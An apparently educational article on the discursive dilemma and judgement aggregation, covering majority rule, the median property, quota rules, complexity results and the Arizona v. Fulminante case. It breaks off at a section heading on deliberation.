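# Majority judgement and the discursive dilemma: the logic of collective attitudes formed by voting

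## How consistent judges can produce an inconsistent verdict

The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes by majority on logically connected propositions and the majority opinions contradict each other, even though each member's opinions are consistent. Legal scholars first studied the problem systematically in courts where several judges decide a case together. Philosophers, economists and logicians then found it in committees, parties and governments, and their work grew into judgement aggregation, the theory of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgements into collective ones.

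Three judges and any two logically independent propositions, p and q, are enough to produce an inconsistent majority verdict. Suppose judge 1 accepts both propositions, judge 2 accepts only p, and judge 3 accepts only q. Each judge is consistent, so judge 1 also accepts "p and q", while judges 2 and 3 reject it.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
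| Judge 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

This pattern of votes is the standard profile and will be the running example. A court that adopts the majority view on each proposition accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true, although no judge holds all three views.

The inconsistency arises because the majorities for p and q only partly overlap. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, and judges 1 and 3 accept q, but only judge 1 accepts both, and one judge in three is a minority. In a group of any size, two majorities must share at least one member, but the shared members may be a minority, and only they accept "p and q". List and Pettit (2002) give this as the general explanation of such cases in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*.

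### Definitions

The *agenda* is the finite set of propositions the group decides on, and it contains the negation of each of its members. The agenda of the standard profile is {p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p ∧ q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Double negations cancel, which keeps the set finite. A *judgement set* contains the propositions on the agenda that a person or group accepts, and to reject a proposition is to accept its negation. Judgements in this sense have no degrees, so someone who judges that rain is 70 per cent likely simply accepts a proposition about likelihood.

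A *profile* lists one judgement set for each member of the group. The standard profile consists of

- judge 1: {p, q, p ∧ q}
- judge 2: {p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)}
- judge 3: {¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}

Under *majority rule*, the group accepts exactly those propositions that more than half of its members accept. If the n members have judgement sets J₁, …, Jₙ, the group's set contains a proposition φ on the agenda when more than n/2 of these sets contain it. For the standard profile, the group's set is {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}.

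A judgement set is *consistent* if it yields no contradiction in the logic in use, which is classical logic unless the text names another. It is *complete* if, for each proposition on the agenda, it contains either that proposition or its negation. It is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows from the propositions accepted. Each of the three judges has a judgement set with all three properties. The majority set, which contains p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), is complete but inconsistent. It is also not deductively closed, because p ∧ q follows from p and q but is missing.

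A set that is complete and consistent is automatically closed. Suppose φ followed from such a set without belonging to it. By completeness, the set would contain ¬φ. It would then entail both φ and ¬φ, so it would be inconsistent. Many authors therefore require only completeness and consistency.

If the number of members is odd and each member's set of judgements is complete and consistent, every member accepts exactly one of φ and ¬φ, so exactly one of the two propositions gets more than half the votes. The majority's set is therefore complete, though with an even number of members a tie can leave a gap. The majority's set also never contains both a proposition and its negation. Any inconsistency in the set must therefore involve several propositions, and a group that considers one question at a time will not notice it.

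Authors differ slightly over which condition the group's judgements violate. List and Pettit call a set consistent as long as it doesn't contain both a proposition and its negation. The set {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} passes this narrow test but fails closure; once the group adds what follows from its views, it accepts both p ∧ q and ¬(p ∧ q). *The theory of judgment aggregation*, a later survey by List (2009), uses a wider test and counts a set as consistent only if all its propositions can be true together. We use the wider test here.

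### Two ways to reach a verdict

List and Pettit take an example from *The One and the Many* (1993), by the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant has broken a contract. Let p be the proposition that a valid contract forbade a certain act, q that the defendant did it, and r that the defendant is liable. Under the law, the defendant is liable if and only if p and q are both true, so a judge who rejects either of them must reject r.

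If the judges hold the opinions in the standard profile, two ways of deciding the case lead to opposite verdicts. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the group votes on the reasons and deduces the conclusion from the result. The judges find for p by two votes to one and for q by two votes to one, and nobody disputes the rule, so the defendant is liable. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, each judge draws a conclusion privately and the group votes only on the conclusion. Judge 1 votes for liability and judges 2 and 3 vote against it, so the defendant is not liable. Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox. Kornhauser and Sager (2004) observe in *The Many as One* that the two procedures give the same verdict in most cases, which may be why courts can go a long time without explicitly choosing between them.

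The two procedures differ in who does the reasoning. Porello (2017) points out in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes* that when the court votes on the reasons, only a minority of its members have themselves inferred r from p and q. Only Judge 1 accepts both premises. The court as a body infers r from premises that different majorities accepted.

Suppose the court announces the majority view on every proposition, including the rule. It is then committed to p, to q, to "if p and q, then r", and to ¬r, which is a contradiction. List stresses that this differs from the doctrinal paradox, which is a disagreement between two procedures and arises only once someone has sorted the propositions into premises and a conclusion. The contradiction can arise without that sorting and without a legal rule from outside the agenda. In List's example, a government considers whether it can afford a budget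 deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can, and whether it should spend more on health care. A third of the members accept all three propositions, a third accept only that the deficit is affordable, and a third accept only the conditional. Two thirds then hold that the deficit is affordable, two thirds accept the conditional, and two thirds hold that the government should not spend more on health care.

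This is a dilemma as well as a paradox because a group has to give something up to escape it. If the group lets its members' votes settle each proposition separately, it risks contradicting itself, but if it makes sure that its views are consistent, it must sometimes overrule a majority. List and Pettit call the two things at stake individual responsiveness and collective rationality. Voting on the reasons is one way of choosing rationality, but the court could equally keep its majority verdict on the conclusion and give up one of the premises.

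In the standard profile, the court can restore consistency by reversing its view of p, q, or p ∧ q. Each reversal goes against two of the three judges and leaves the court with exactly the opinions of one judge: judge 3 if it rejects p, judge 2 if it rejects q, and judge 1 if it accepts p ∧ q. Kornhauser and Sager hold that neither voting on the reasons nor voting on the conclusion is always better, and they would have the judges vote separately on which method to use.

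### From courts to groups in general

The observation is older than the literature on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, Poisson seems to have noticed a problem with the same structure as the discursive dilemma in 1837. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds early versions of the dilemma in a 1922 article by the Italian legal theorist Vacca, which other authors date to 1921, and in a 1952 article by Guilbaud, whose title refers to "the logical problem of aggregation".

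Guilbaud had in mind an even older puzzle. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can rank three candidates in a circle. The standard example uses three judges. Let p be "x is better than y", q "y is better than z", and r "x is better than z". Anyone who ranks the candidates from best to worst must accept that if p and q, then r. Judge 1 accepts all three and so ranks them x, y, z. Judge 2 accepts only p and so ranks them z, x, y. Judge 3 accepts only q and so ranks them y, z, x. Majorities therefore prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

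Kornhauser and Sager began the modern discussion in *Unpacking the Court* (1986), where they asked how a court's performance depends on that of its judges. They argued that a court will act consistently from case to case if each of its judges does, but that no such simple relation holds for coherence. ("Consistently" here refers to conduct across cases, not to logical consistency as defined above.) Kornhauser introduced the name "doctrinal paradox" in a 1992 article.

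Pettit coined the term "discursive dilemma" in 2001 because the problem can arise wherever people reason together about connected questions. His 2002 paper with List gives examples. A promotions committee has to judge a candidate's qualifications, experience and likely relations with colleagues before it judges whether to promote the candidate. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending, then have to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. The party never considers all three questions at the same meeting, and its decisions can come to contradict each other over the year.

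List and Pettit also describe a firm owned by three employees, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. The first employee doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot bear the loss. Each premise passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the premises will make the sacrifice even though all three members oppose it. This can happen because, with three premises, there may be no member who belongs to every majority, whereas with two premises at least one member must belong to both.

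Disjunctions can produce the same inconsistency as conjunctions. If one member accepts only p, another accepts only q and a third accepts neither, the majority rejects p, rejects q, and accepts "p or q". List and Pettit proved that every procedure that shares certain features with majority voting has the same problem. They also built the first formal model of the subject, and the definitions above come from it.

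### *Arizona v. Fulminante*

The U.S. Supreme Court faced this problem in *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991). Oreste Fulminante was in a federal prison in New York when another inmate, Anthony Sarivola, offered to protect him from fellow prisoners if he told the truth about his stepdaughter's death in Arizona. Sarivola was a paid FBI informant. Fulminante confessed to killing her, and an Arizona jury later convicted him of murder, but the state's supreme court ordered a new trial without the confession. The U.S. Supreme Court justices considered three questions. Had Sarivola coerced the confession? If so, could a court apply harmless-error analysis, which lets a conviction stand when the judges are sure beyond reasonable doubt that a mistake at the trial did no harm? And if it could, was using the confession at trial harmless?

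| Justices | Coerced? | Does harmless-error analysis apply? | Harmless here? | New trial, by own reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | yes | no | no | yes |
| Scalia | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kennedy | no | yes | no | no |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | no | yes | yes | no |
| Souter | no | yes | no stated view | no |
| Majority | yes, 5–4 | yes, 5–4 | no, 5–3 | no, 5–4 |

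The last column shows the outcome that each Justice's own answers imply, not a vote that the Justices cast. Fulminante was entitled to a new trial if Sarivola had coerced the confession and either harmless-error analysis was unavailable or the error had done harm. Under this rule, only four Justices' answers require a new trial, but the majority answers to the three questions together require one.

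Justice Kennedy resolved the conflict. He thought the confession voluntary, which alone would have been a reason to let the conviction stand. But five colleagues had found coercion, and "in the interests of providing a clear mandate" to the Arizona court he accepted their finding, judged that the error was not harmless, and supplied the fifth vote for a new trial. Because he chose to defer, the outcome was the same as it would have been under the premise-based procedure. Justice Souter's silence on the third question shows that real judgement sets are not always complete.

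Logicians tend to describe the case more simply. Porello reports only three of the nine votes and two questions, whether the confession was coerced and whether it affected the outcome of the trial. The three votes match those of White, Scalia and Kennedy, and they form a standard profile. Porello omits the dispute over whether harmless-error analysis applied at all, which White and three colleagues lost. Porello also says the case first prompted the study of judgement aggregation, but Kornhauser and Sager's first article appeared five years before the case.

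### What kind of attitude a majority verdict is

Philosophers call belief, desire and intention *propositional attitudes*, which are stances towards a proposition, as when a juror believes that a witness lied. People also ascribe such attitudes to groups, and they may mean different things by it. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), List distinguishes three meanings.

A *common* attitude is one that every member of the group holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe one another to hold, and so on. An example is the belief that a banknote has value, and the note would typically become worthless if people stopped sharing that belief. An *aggregate* attitude summarises the members' attitudes by some rule, such as a majority or an average. Climate scientists' belief in human-induced climate change is an example. A *corporate* attitude belongs to the group itself,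 as an agent that has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them. List counts commercial corporations among such agents, so a firm's desire to enter a new market could be a corporate attitude even if few of its staff cared about it.

In the standard profile the judges have no common attitudes, because no proposition on the agenda has the support of all three. Any common attitudes would have been consistent, since judge 1 would hold all of them and judge 1 is consistent. Their aggregate attitudes under majority rule are p, q and ¬(p ∧ q).

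Majority attitudes are always aggregate, so they presuppose very little about the group. Its members need no shared goal or joint intention. Porello gives the example of three smoke sensors in different parts of a room, with an alarm that depends on their combined readings. Waiting for unanimity would be foolish because the smoke may not yet have reached one of the sensors. List goes further and allows that people can have aggregate attitudes even if they have nothing in common except their date of birth.

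List also holds that an aggregate attitude to a proposition depends only on what the members think of that proposition. Majority rule meets this condition, but the premise-based procedure does not, because it makes the group's view of r depend on the votes on p and q. List therefore doubts that the procedure's results are aggregate attitudes, and suggests treating them as corrected versions of such attitudes, or as attitudes the group might hold if it were an agent.

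How much an inconsistent majority matters depends on what kind of attitude it is taken to express. List finds nothing surprising in an opinion poll whose majorities contradict one another, since the people polled are not a single agent and nobody has to act on all their answers at once. A court has to act, and List names the U.S. Supreme Court as a group that arguably is an agent. Porello notes that an agent cannot hold inconsistent attitudes at the same time. If classical logic sets the standard of consistency, a court that adopts every view its majorities accept will therefore sometimes fail to qualify as an agent.

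## Which questions a majority can always answer consistently

Whether majority voting guarantees consistent judgements depends on how the propositions on the agenda can contradict each other. A committee that votes only on p is always consistent, whatever its members think, because p and ¬p cannot both win more than half the votes. The standard profile shows that the committee loses this guarantee if it also votes on q and on "p and q".

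### Minimally inconsistent sets

An inconsistent set may contain propositions that play no part in the contradiction. The set {p, ¬p, q} is inconsistent, but q has nothing to do with it. A *minimally inconsistent set* has no such idle members: it is inconsistent, but becomes consistent if it loses any one of them. The agenda of the standard profile has six minimally inconsistent sets:

- {p, ¬p}, {q, ¬q} and {p ∧ q, ¬(p ∧ q)}
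- {¬p, p ∧ q} and {¬q, p ∧ q}
- {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}

The three-member set is the majority verdict in the standard profile. Any two of its members are compatible, and each judge accepts exactly two.

Every inconsistent set contains a minimally inconsistent one, which can be found by going through the propositions one by one and removing each one that the remaining set doesn't need to be inconsistent. Dietrich and List (2007) write in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* that each minimally inconsistent set represents one particular way in which an inconsistency can arise. A voting rule therefore always gives consistent results on an agenda if the group can never accept every member of any minimally inconsistent set.

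### The median property

An agenda has the *median property* if every minimally inconsistent subset has at most two members. For any odd number of voters of at least three, majority rule gives a consistent verdict on every profile exactly when the agenda has this property. The theorem comes from Nehring and Puppe, who stated it more abstractly in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice* (2007).

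The property takes its name from median spaces, in which any three points have a median, a point that lies between each pair of them. One judgement set lies between two others if it contains everything that those two have in common. A median of three judgement sets must therefore contain whatever any two of them share, which is what a majority of three voters accepts. In the standard profile, the only candidate for a median is {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, which is inconsistent.

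To prove the theorem, suppose first that the agenda has the median property but that some majority verdict is inconsistent. The verdict then contains a minimally inconsistent set with one or two members. A single proposition that contradicts itself cannot win, because no consistent voter accepts it. If the set has two members, more than half the voters accept each one. Any two majorities share a voter, so some voter accepts both propositions, which contradicts the assumption that every voter is consistent. This half of the proof also works for even numbers of voters and for voters who leave some questions open.

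Suppose that the agenda lacks the median property, so that it has a minimally inconsistent set with at least three members, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ among them. Suppose also that the voters form three groups, A, B and C, any two of which make a majority. Let group A reject only φ₁ from the set, group B only φ₂ and group C only φ₃. Each voter's opinions are consistent, because a minimally inconsistent set becomes consistent when it loses a member. Each voter can extend these opinions to the whole agenda, because any proposition, or failing that its negation, can be added to a consistent set without making it inconsistent. Two of the three groups accept φ₁, and the same is true of φ₂ and φ₃, while everyone accepts the rest of the set. Every member of the set therefore wins a majority, so the verdict is inconsistent.

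Five voters can form groups of two, two and one. For the set {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)}, they vote as follows.

| | p | q | ¬(p ∧ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 (group A) | reject | accept | accept |
| Voters 3 and 4 (group B) | accept | reject | accept |
| Voter 5 (group C) | accept | accept | reject |
| Votes in favour | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The standard profile follows the same construction, with one judge in each group.

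The construction requires each group to contain fewer than half the voters. This is possible for every odd number from three upwards and every even number from six upwards. The two exceptions that Dietrich and List identify are two and four voters, where majority rule is less prone to inconsistency but can produce ties. With two voters, a majority means both of them, so the verdict contains only what both accept and is always consistent. With four voters, a majority means three. Three propositions would need nine acceptances to win, but each voter can accept at most two members of a minimally inconsistent set of three, which makes eight. Majority rule among four voters can therefore produce an inconsistent verdict only if some minimally inconsistent set has four or more members.

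If an agenda lacks the median property, a majority can reach an inconsistent verdict, but how often this happens depends on the pattern of the voters' opinions. Whether an agenda has the property also depends on the logic in use, since a weaker logic may count fewer sets of propositions as inconsistent. *Judgment Aggregation in Non-Classical Logics* (Porello 2017) explores this possibility.

### Safe and unsafe agendas

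The median property can hold for any number of questions. If the questions are logically unconnected, the only minimally inconsistent sets are pairs such as {p, ¬p}, so a town council can vote on a hundred unrelated proposals without contradicting itself.

But a shared constraint can connect questions that look unrelated. Suppose the council can afford any two of a pool, a library and a park, but not all three. One member supports the pool and the park, another the library and the park, and a third the pool and the library. Each member stays within the budget, but each project has a majority, so the council approves all three. Grandi uses votes of this pattern to illustrate the multiple election paradox, in which the winning combination is one nobody voted for. Given the budget, the three approvals form a minimally inconsistent set of size three. With a tighter budget that covered only one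 project, any two approvals would already be inconsistent, and the majority could never overspend.

Grandi turns this observation into a test of the constraint. With an odd number of voters, majority rule always respects a constraint exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a list of conditions that each concern at most two of the questions. "Not both the pool and the library" and "if the pool, then the car park" are both such conditions. "Not all three projects" fails the test because it cannot be reworded as a list of such conditions.

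A majority can also always answer consistently when the propositions form a chain, each implying the next. Suppose a committee has to judge whether a bridge will cost at least 30 million pounds, at least 20 million, and at least 10 million. Members can contradict themselves only by accepting a higher figure and rejecting a lower one, so every minimally inconsistent set is a pair, however many figures the committee considers. If three members estimate the cost at 12, 25 and 40 million, the majority holds that it will be at least 20 million but less than 30 million. This matches the median estimate, as the majority's answers will in any group with an odd number of members.

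A majority can always answer consistently when the group votes on a conjunction and only one of its parts. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives the example of an agenda containing p, p ∧ q and their negations. Its only minimally inconsistent sets are the two proposition–negation pairs and {¬p, p ∧ q}. A court could therefore avoid contradicting itself by never voting on q. But in the standard profile it would accept p and reject p ∧ q, which together imply ¬q, even though two of the three judges think ¬q is false.

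Majority voting on questions linked by a conditional can produce inconsistent answers if the group also votes on the conditional. If everyone takes for granted that p implies q, then p and ¬q are inconsistent, and the majority's answers on p and q will not conflict. If the conditional is on the agenda, majorities can accept all of p, if p then q, and ¬q, because any two of these are compatible even though the three together are not. List's example of a government considering a budget deficit has this structure.

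Biconditionals give even more opportunities for contradiction. Dietrich and List imagine a government of three that must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. One member accepts all three propositions. Another thinks there are no weapons but action is right anyway, and so rejects the biconditional. The third accepts the biconditional but thinks there are no weapons and action is wrong. The majority concludes that the country has no weapons, that action is right, and that action is right if and only if the country has the weapons. This agenda has four minimally inconsistent sets of three propositions, whereas the agenda with an ordinary conditional has only one.

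Elections between parties can also fail the test, as shown by a paradox later named after Ostrogorski, a political writer who in 1902 criticised party government and favoured more direct democracy. Suppose each voter supports whichever of two parties they agree with on most of three issues. In Grandi's version with five voters, two agree with the Mountain Party on everything, and each of the other three agrees with it on a single issue, a different one each time. The Mountain Party's position wins every issue by three votes to two, but the Plain Party wins the election by the same margin. Under the voters' rule, agreeing with the Mountain Party on one issue, agreeing with it on another and not supporting it form a minimally inconsistent set of three judgements.

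### Raising the quota

If a simple majority is unsafe, a group can demand more votes before it accepts a proposition. Dietrich and List prove how many it needs. Let n be the number of voters, m the number of votes that any proposition needs, and k the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda, with k at least 2. The group's verdict is consistent for every profile exactly when

m > n − n/k,

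or, put as a share of the votes, when the quota exceeds (k − 1)/k. For k = 2 this means more than half, which is majority rule on an agenda with the median property. For k = 3 it means more than two thirds, and for k = 4 more than three quarters.

To prove this, suppose the quota satisfies the condition but the group accepts every member of some minimally inconsistent set. For each member, at most n − m voters fail to support it, which is fewer than n/k. The set has at most k members, so fewer than n voters fail to support at least one of them. At least one voter must therefore accept the whole set, which is impossible if every voter is consistent.

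If the quota m is too low, k(n − m) is at least n, so the n voters can divide into k groups of at most n − m people each. Suppose each group rejects a different one of the k propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set and accepts the rest. Every proposition in the set then gets at least m votes, so the voters collectively accept the whole inconsistent set.

With ten voters and an agenda with k = 3, the quota must exceed 6⅔, so a proposition needs seven votes to pass. If p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) each had seven votes, at most three voters would reject each proposition. That makes at most nine voters who reject any of them, so at least one voter would have to accept all three, which is inconsistent. A simple majority of six is too low a quota, because if four voters reject p, three others reject q, and the remaining three reject ¬(p ∧ q), the propositions receive six, seven and seven votes,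 and all three pass.

The table gives the smallest safe quota for groups of various sizes.

| Largest minimally inconsistent set | 3 voters | 9 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 members | 2 | 5 | 6 | 51 |
| 3 members | 3 | 7 | 7 | 67 |
| 4 members | 3 | 7 | 8 | 76 |
| 5 members | 3 | 8 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 members | 3 | 9 | 10 | 91 |

A court of three judges gains little from this remedy, since it would need unanimity even for the standard agenda. Larger groups can meet the quota without unanimity, but the quota rises towards unanimity as the propositions become more closely connected. In rankings, for example, a circle like Condorcet's that runs through k candidates is a minimally inconsistent set of k preferences. To rule out circles among ten candidates, a group would need more than 90 per cent of its members to agree before it ranked one candidate above another. In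 this way, Dietrich and List recover a result about preferences that Craven published in 1971 and Ferejohn and Grether in 1974.

### What a higher quota costs

A group with a high quota often has no opinion. If the quota is seven of ten voters, and six accept p while four accept ¬p, the group accepts neither proposition and its judgement set is incomplete. In *Arizona v. Fulminante*, given the rule that connected the Justices' answers, the largest minimally inconsistent sets have three members. A quota that guaranteed consistency would therefore have required seven of the nine Justices to agree on an answer, and no answer had more than five votes. The Court would have avoided contradicting itself but decided nothing, though it still had to either order a new trial or let the conviction stand.

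Deductive closure can also fail. Suppose seven of the ten voters accept p and seven accept q, but only four accept both. The group accepts p and q separately, but accepts neither "p and q", which has four votes, nor its negation, which has six. Its views are consistent but leave out an obvious consequence. Raising the quota to nine doesn't solve this, because one voter may reject p and another q, which leaves "p and q" with eight votes. Dietrich and List prove that when k is greater than 2, a single quota for all propositions guarantees closure only if it requires unanimity.

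On an agenda with the median property, a majority accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from the group's consistent views. Each such proposition either follows from just one of those views or is a truth of logic that everyone accepts. If it follows from one view, anyone who accepts that view also accepts the proposition, so the proposition has at least as many votes.

Unanimity keeps the group's views consistent and closed on every agenda, but it leaves the group with no view on any disputed question. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) find the same trade-off in the philosophy of language by treating the rival ways of making a word precise as voters. On supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, a sentence is true only if it is true on every admissible interpretation, which amounts to a unanimity rule. If "fish" can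 mean either any sea creature or only what biologists call fish, then "whale oil is fish oil" is neither true nor false.

### Different quotas for different propositions

Groups often require more votes for some decisions than for others, as when a constitutional amendment needs a larger majority than an ordinary law. Dietrich and List extend their theorem to such rules. Let s(φ) be n minus the number of votes required to accept φ, so that φ can pass with up to s(φ) of the n voters not supporting it. The rule is consistent for every profile exactly when the values of s add up to less than n in each minimally inconsistent set. To guarantee an answer to every question as well, s(φ) and s(¬φ) must add up to exactly n − 1 for every proposition φ on the agenda.

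These conditions leave very little choice in the running example. Write c for "p and q". The set {p, q, ¬c} gives

s(p) + s(q) + s(¬c) ≤ n − 1.

The set {¬p, c} gives s(¬p) + s(c) ≤ n − 1. Replacing s(¬p) by n − 1 − s(p), and s(c) by n − 1 − s(¬c), turns this into

s(p) + s(¬c) ≥ n − 1.

The two inequalities together force s(q) to be zero, and the same argument with {¬q, c} forces s(p) to be zero. It follows that s(¬c) is n − 1. Accepting p, q or "p and q" therefore takes every vote, and a single voter can reject any of them against everyone else. In the standard profile, the court's verdict would be consistent and complete, but it would reject both p and q, although a majority accepts each of them.

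Dietrich and List do the same calculation for the agenda of p, q and "if p then q". The only quotas that guarantee consistent answers require unanimity for p but only one vote each for q and the conditional. They call this "a questionable aggregation rule". For the agenda with the biconditional, no combination of quotas guarantees consistency.

They add that this last result depends on reading "if and only if" in the classical way, as true whenever its two sides are both true or both false. It could instead be a claim about what would be right if the facts were different, and someone could then deny it whatever they think about the weapons and the action. On that reading, a group could decide those two questions by simple majority and accept the biconditional only if everyone does. Simple majorities on all three questions could still be inconsistent, because accepting the biconditional and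 just one of its sides remains contradictory.

### How hard it is to check an agenda

For a court with three or four questions, anyone can list the minimally inconsistent sets by hand, but a long agenda has too many sets to check this way. Twenty propositions and their negations yield about 3.5 billion sets that don't contain both a proposition and its negation, and checking whether even one of these is consistent may take a long time. Some methods are faster than checking every set, but Endriss and colleagues prove that the problem is hard for any method. Specifically, they show that deciding whether an agenda has the median property is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ.

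A simpler problem, satisfiability, helps explain the class. The task is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the formula true. No known method is fast for every formula, but a computer can quickly check a proposed assignment. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have evidence that a computer can check quickly, and satisfiability is as hard as any problem in NP.

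Π₂ᵖ contains problems that seem harder still. For these, a computer could quickly check the evidence for a "no" answer only with the help of an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any satisfiability problem at once. The evidence that an agenda lacks the median property would be an inconsistent set of propositions with no inconsistent subset of one or two members. To check it, the computer would ask the oracle whether the whole set is consistent and whether each of the small subsets is. Testing for the median property is complete for this class, which means that it is as hard as any problem in the class. Endriss and colleagues prove that the problem remains complete when the limit is raised from two members to any larger fixed number, so testing whether an agenda suits a given supermajority is no easier.

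Majority rule is guaranteed to give consistent answers only on very simple agendas, and it is very difficult to determine whether an agenda is simple enough. Endriss (2016) calls this "a doubly negative result" in the handbook chapter *Judgment Aggregation*.

Dietrich and List had seemed more optimistic, since they present their conditions as computationally useful. Checking every profile is impractical for large groups: even the standard agenda, which allows only four complete and consistent judgement sets, has over a million profiles for ten voters. Their method instead checks one condition on the quotas for each minimally inconsistent set, which makes six conditions for this agenda, however many people vote. The two findings are compatible because Dietrich and List measure how the work grows with the number of voters once the minimally inconsistent sets are known, whereas Endriss and colleagues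 measure how it grows with the agenda, where finding those sets is the hard part.

The hardness result also concerns the worst case, and many actual agendas may be much easier. Endriss and colleagues point out that existing programs for solving this type of logical problem could check agendas. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for Agenda Safety in Judgment Aggregation*, Endriss, de Haan and Szeider (2016) study which features of an agenda make the check difficult, since knowing them can lead to practical algorithms. Such algorithms would be most useful for systems of software agents that pool their judgements automatically, which might have to check a new agenda for every decision.

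## When patterns of opinion keep majorities consistent, and how often they fail

On an agenda that lacks the median property, majority rule produces an inconsistent verdict only if the members disagree in certain ways. If three judges agree on everything, their majority verdicts on p, q and "p and q" will be consistent. Much less agreement is enough to ensure consistency, sometimes even when the members dispute every proposition on the agenda.

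### Unidimensional alignment

A profile has *unidimensional alignment* if the members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition on the agenda, all its supporters stand to one side of all its opponents. The order must be the same for every proposition, but the dividing point and the side on which supporters stand can vary. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) gives an example with five people, such as judges, who consider p, q, r and the rule that r is true if and only if p and q are both true. Judge A accepts r but rejects p, so A has to reject the rule.

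| | A | B | C | D | E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| q | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| r | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| r if and only if p and q | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The majority agrees with judge C, the median member, on every proposition, and the same is true of any aligned profile with an odd number of members. Suppose the median member accepts φ. Alignment means that φ's supporters all stand to one side of its opponents, so φ cannot have opponents on both sides of the median member. Everyone on at least one side therefore accepts φ, and together with the median member they make up more than half the group. If the median member rejects φ, the same argument shows that more than half the group accepts ¬φ.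 The majority verdict is therefore the median member's judgement set, which is consistent and complete because every member's is.

In an even-sized group, the majority accepts exactly what the two middle members both accept. If those two disagree about a proposition, the dividing point falls between them and the vote is a tie. The group can break such ties and keep its judgements consistent by always siding with the same middle member.

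The judges in the standard profile cannot form such a line, because all three would have to stand at an end and a line has only two ends. Judge 3 must stand at an end because that judge alone rejects p. The same holds for judge 2, who alone rejects q, and for judge 1, who alone accepts "p and q".

List suggests that the line could represent a dimension such as "most liberal" to "most conservative". Each member has a position on it, and each proposition has a threshold where acceptance changes to rejection. The committee that judges the cost of a bridge is always aligned, because its members can be ordered by their estimates. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Majority voting on restricted domains*, describe such cases as a "meta-agreement", in which the members agree on the dimension along which they differ but not on which propositions to accept.

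Requiring a single line for the whole agenda is demanding, since people can be on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones. Dietrich and List prove that majority judgements stay consistent even if the group uses a different line for each minimally inconsistent set, because any inconsistent verdict would contain one of those sets in full.

### Value restriction

Dietrich and List also give a weaker condition that does not require an ordering along a line. A profile is *value-restricted* if every minimally inconsistent set of two or more propositions contains two that nobody in the group accepts together. This generalises a condition that the economist Amartya Sen proposed for preferences in 1966.

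To prove that value restriction is sufficient, suppose that the profile is value-restricted but the majority verdict is inconsistent. The verdict then contains a minimally inconsistent set of at least two propositions. By value restriction, this set includes two propositions that nobody accepts together. But a majority accepts each of them, and any two majorities have at least one person in common, so somebody accepts both, which is a contradiction.

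Pairs such as {p, ¬p} always pass the test, since no consistent person accepts both members. On the agenda of the standard profile, this leaves only {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} to check. The profile is value-restricted if nobody accepts both p and q, or nobody accepts only p, or nobody accepts only q. The standard profile has one judge of each kind, so it is not value-restricted. If nobody accepts only q, the verdict is consistent however many judges hold each of the other views.

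Every aligned profile is value-restricted. In an aligned profile, the supporters of each proposition form a block at the left or right end of the line. If the propositions in a minimally inconsistent set have blocks at both ends, nobody accepts both the one with the smallest left-hand block and the one with the smallest right-hand block. Anyone who did would belong to every block and so accept the whole set, which is impossible for a consistent person. If all the blocks are at the same end, the smallest must be empty for the same reason, so nobody accepts the corresponding proposition.

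A value-restricted profile need not be aligned. Suppose the council from the earlier example, which can afford any two of a pool, a library and a park but not all three, has one member who supports only the pool, another only the library and a third only the park. The three approvals form the only minimally inconsistent set with more than two propositions. Nobody accepts any two of them, so the profile is value-restricted. But it is not aligned, because each member is the sole supporter of a project and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. A majority rejects each project, and these judgements are consistent.

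A majority verdict can also be consistent when alignment and value restriction both fail. If seven of nine judges accept both p and q, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, the majority accepts p, q and "p and q". The two conditions depend only on which judgement sets occur in the group, not on how many people hold each. Dietrich and List also state that a majority verdict is consistent exactly when every minimally inconsistent set contains a proposition without a majority. Checking this requires counting the votes, and the condition doesn't correspond to any recognisable kind of agreement among the members.

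### Whether deliberation helps

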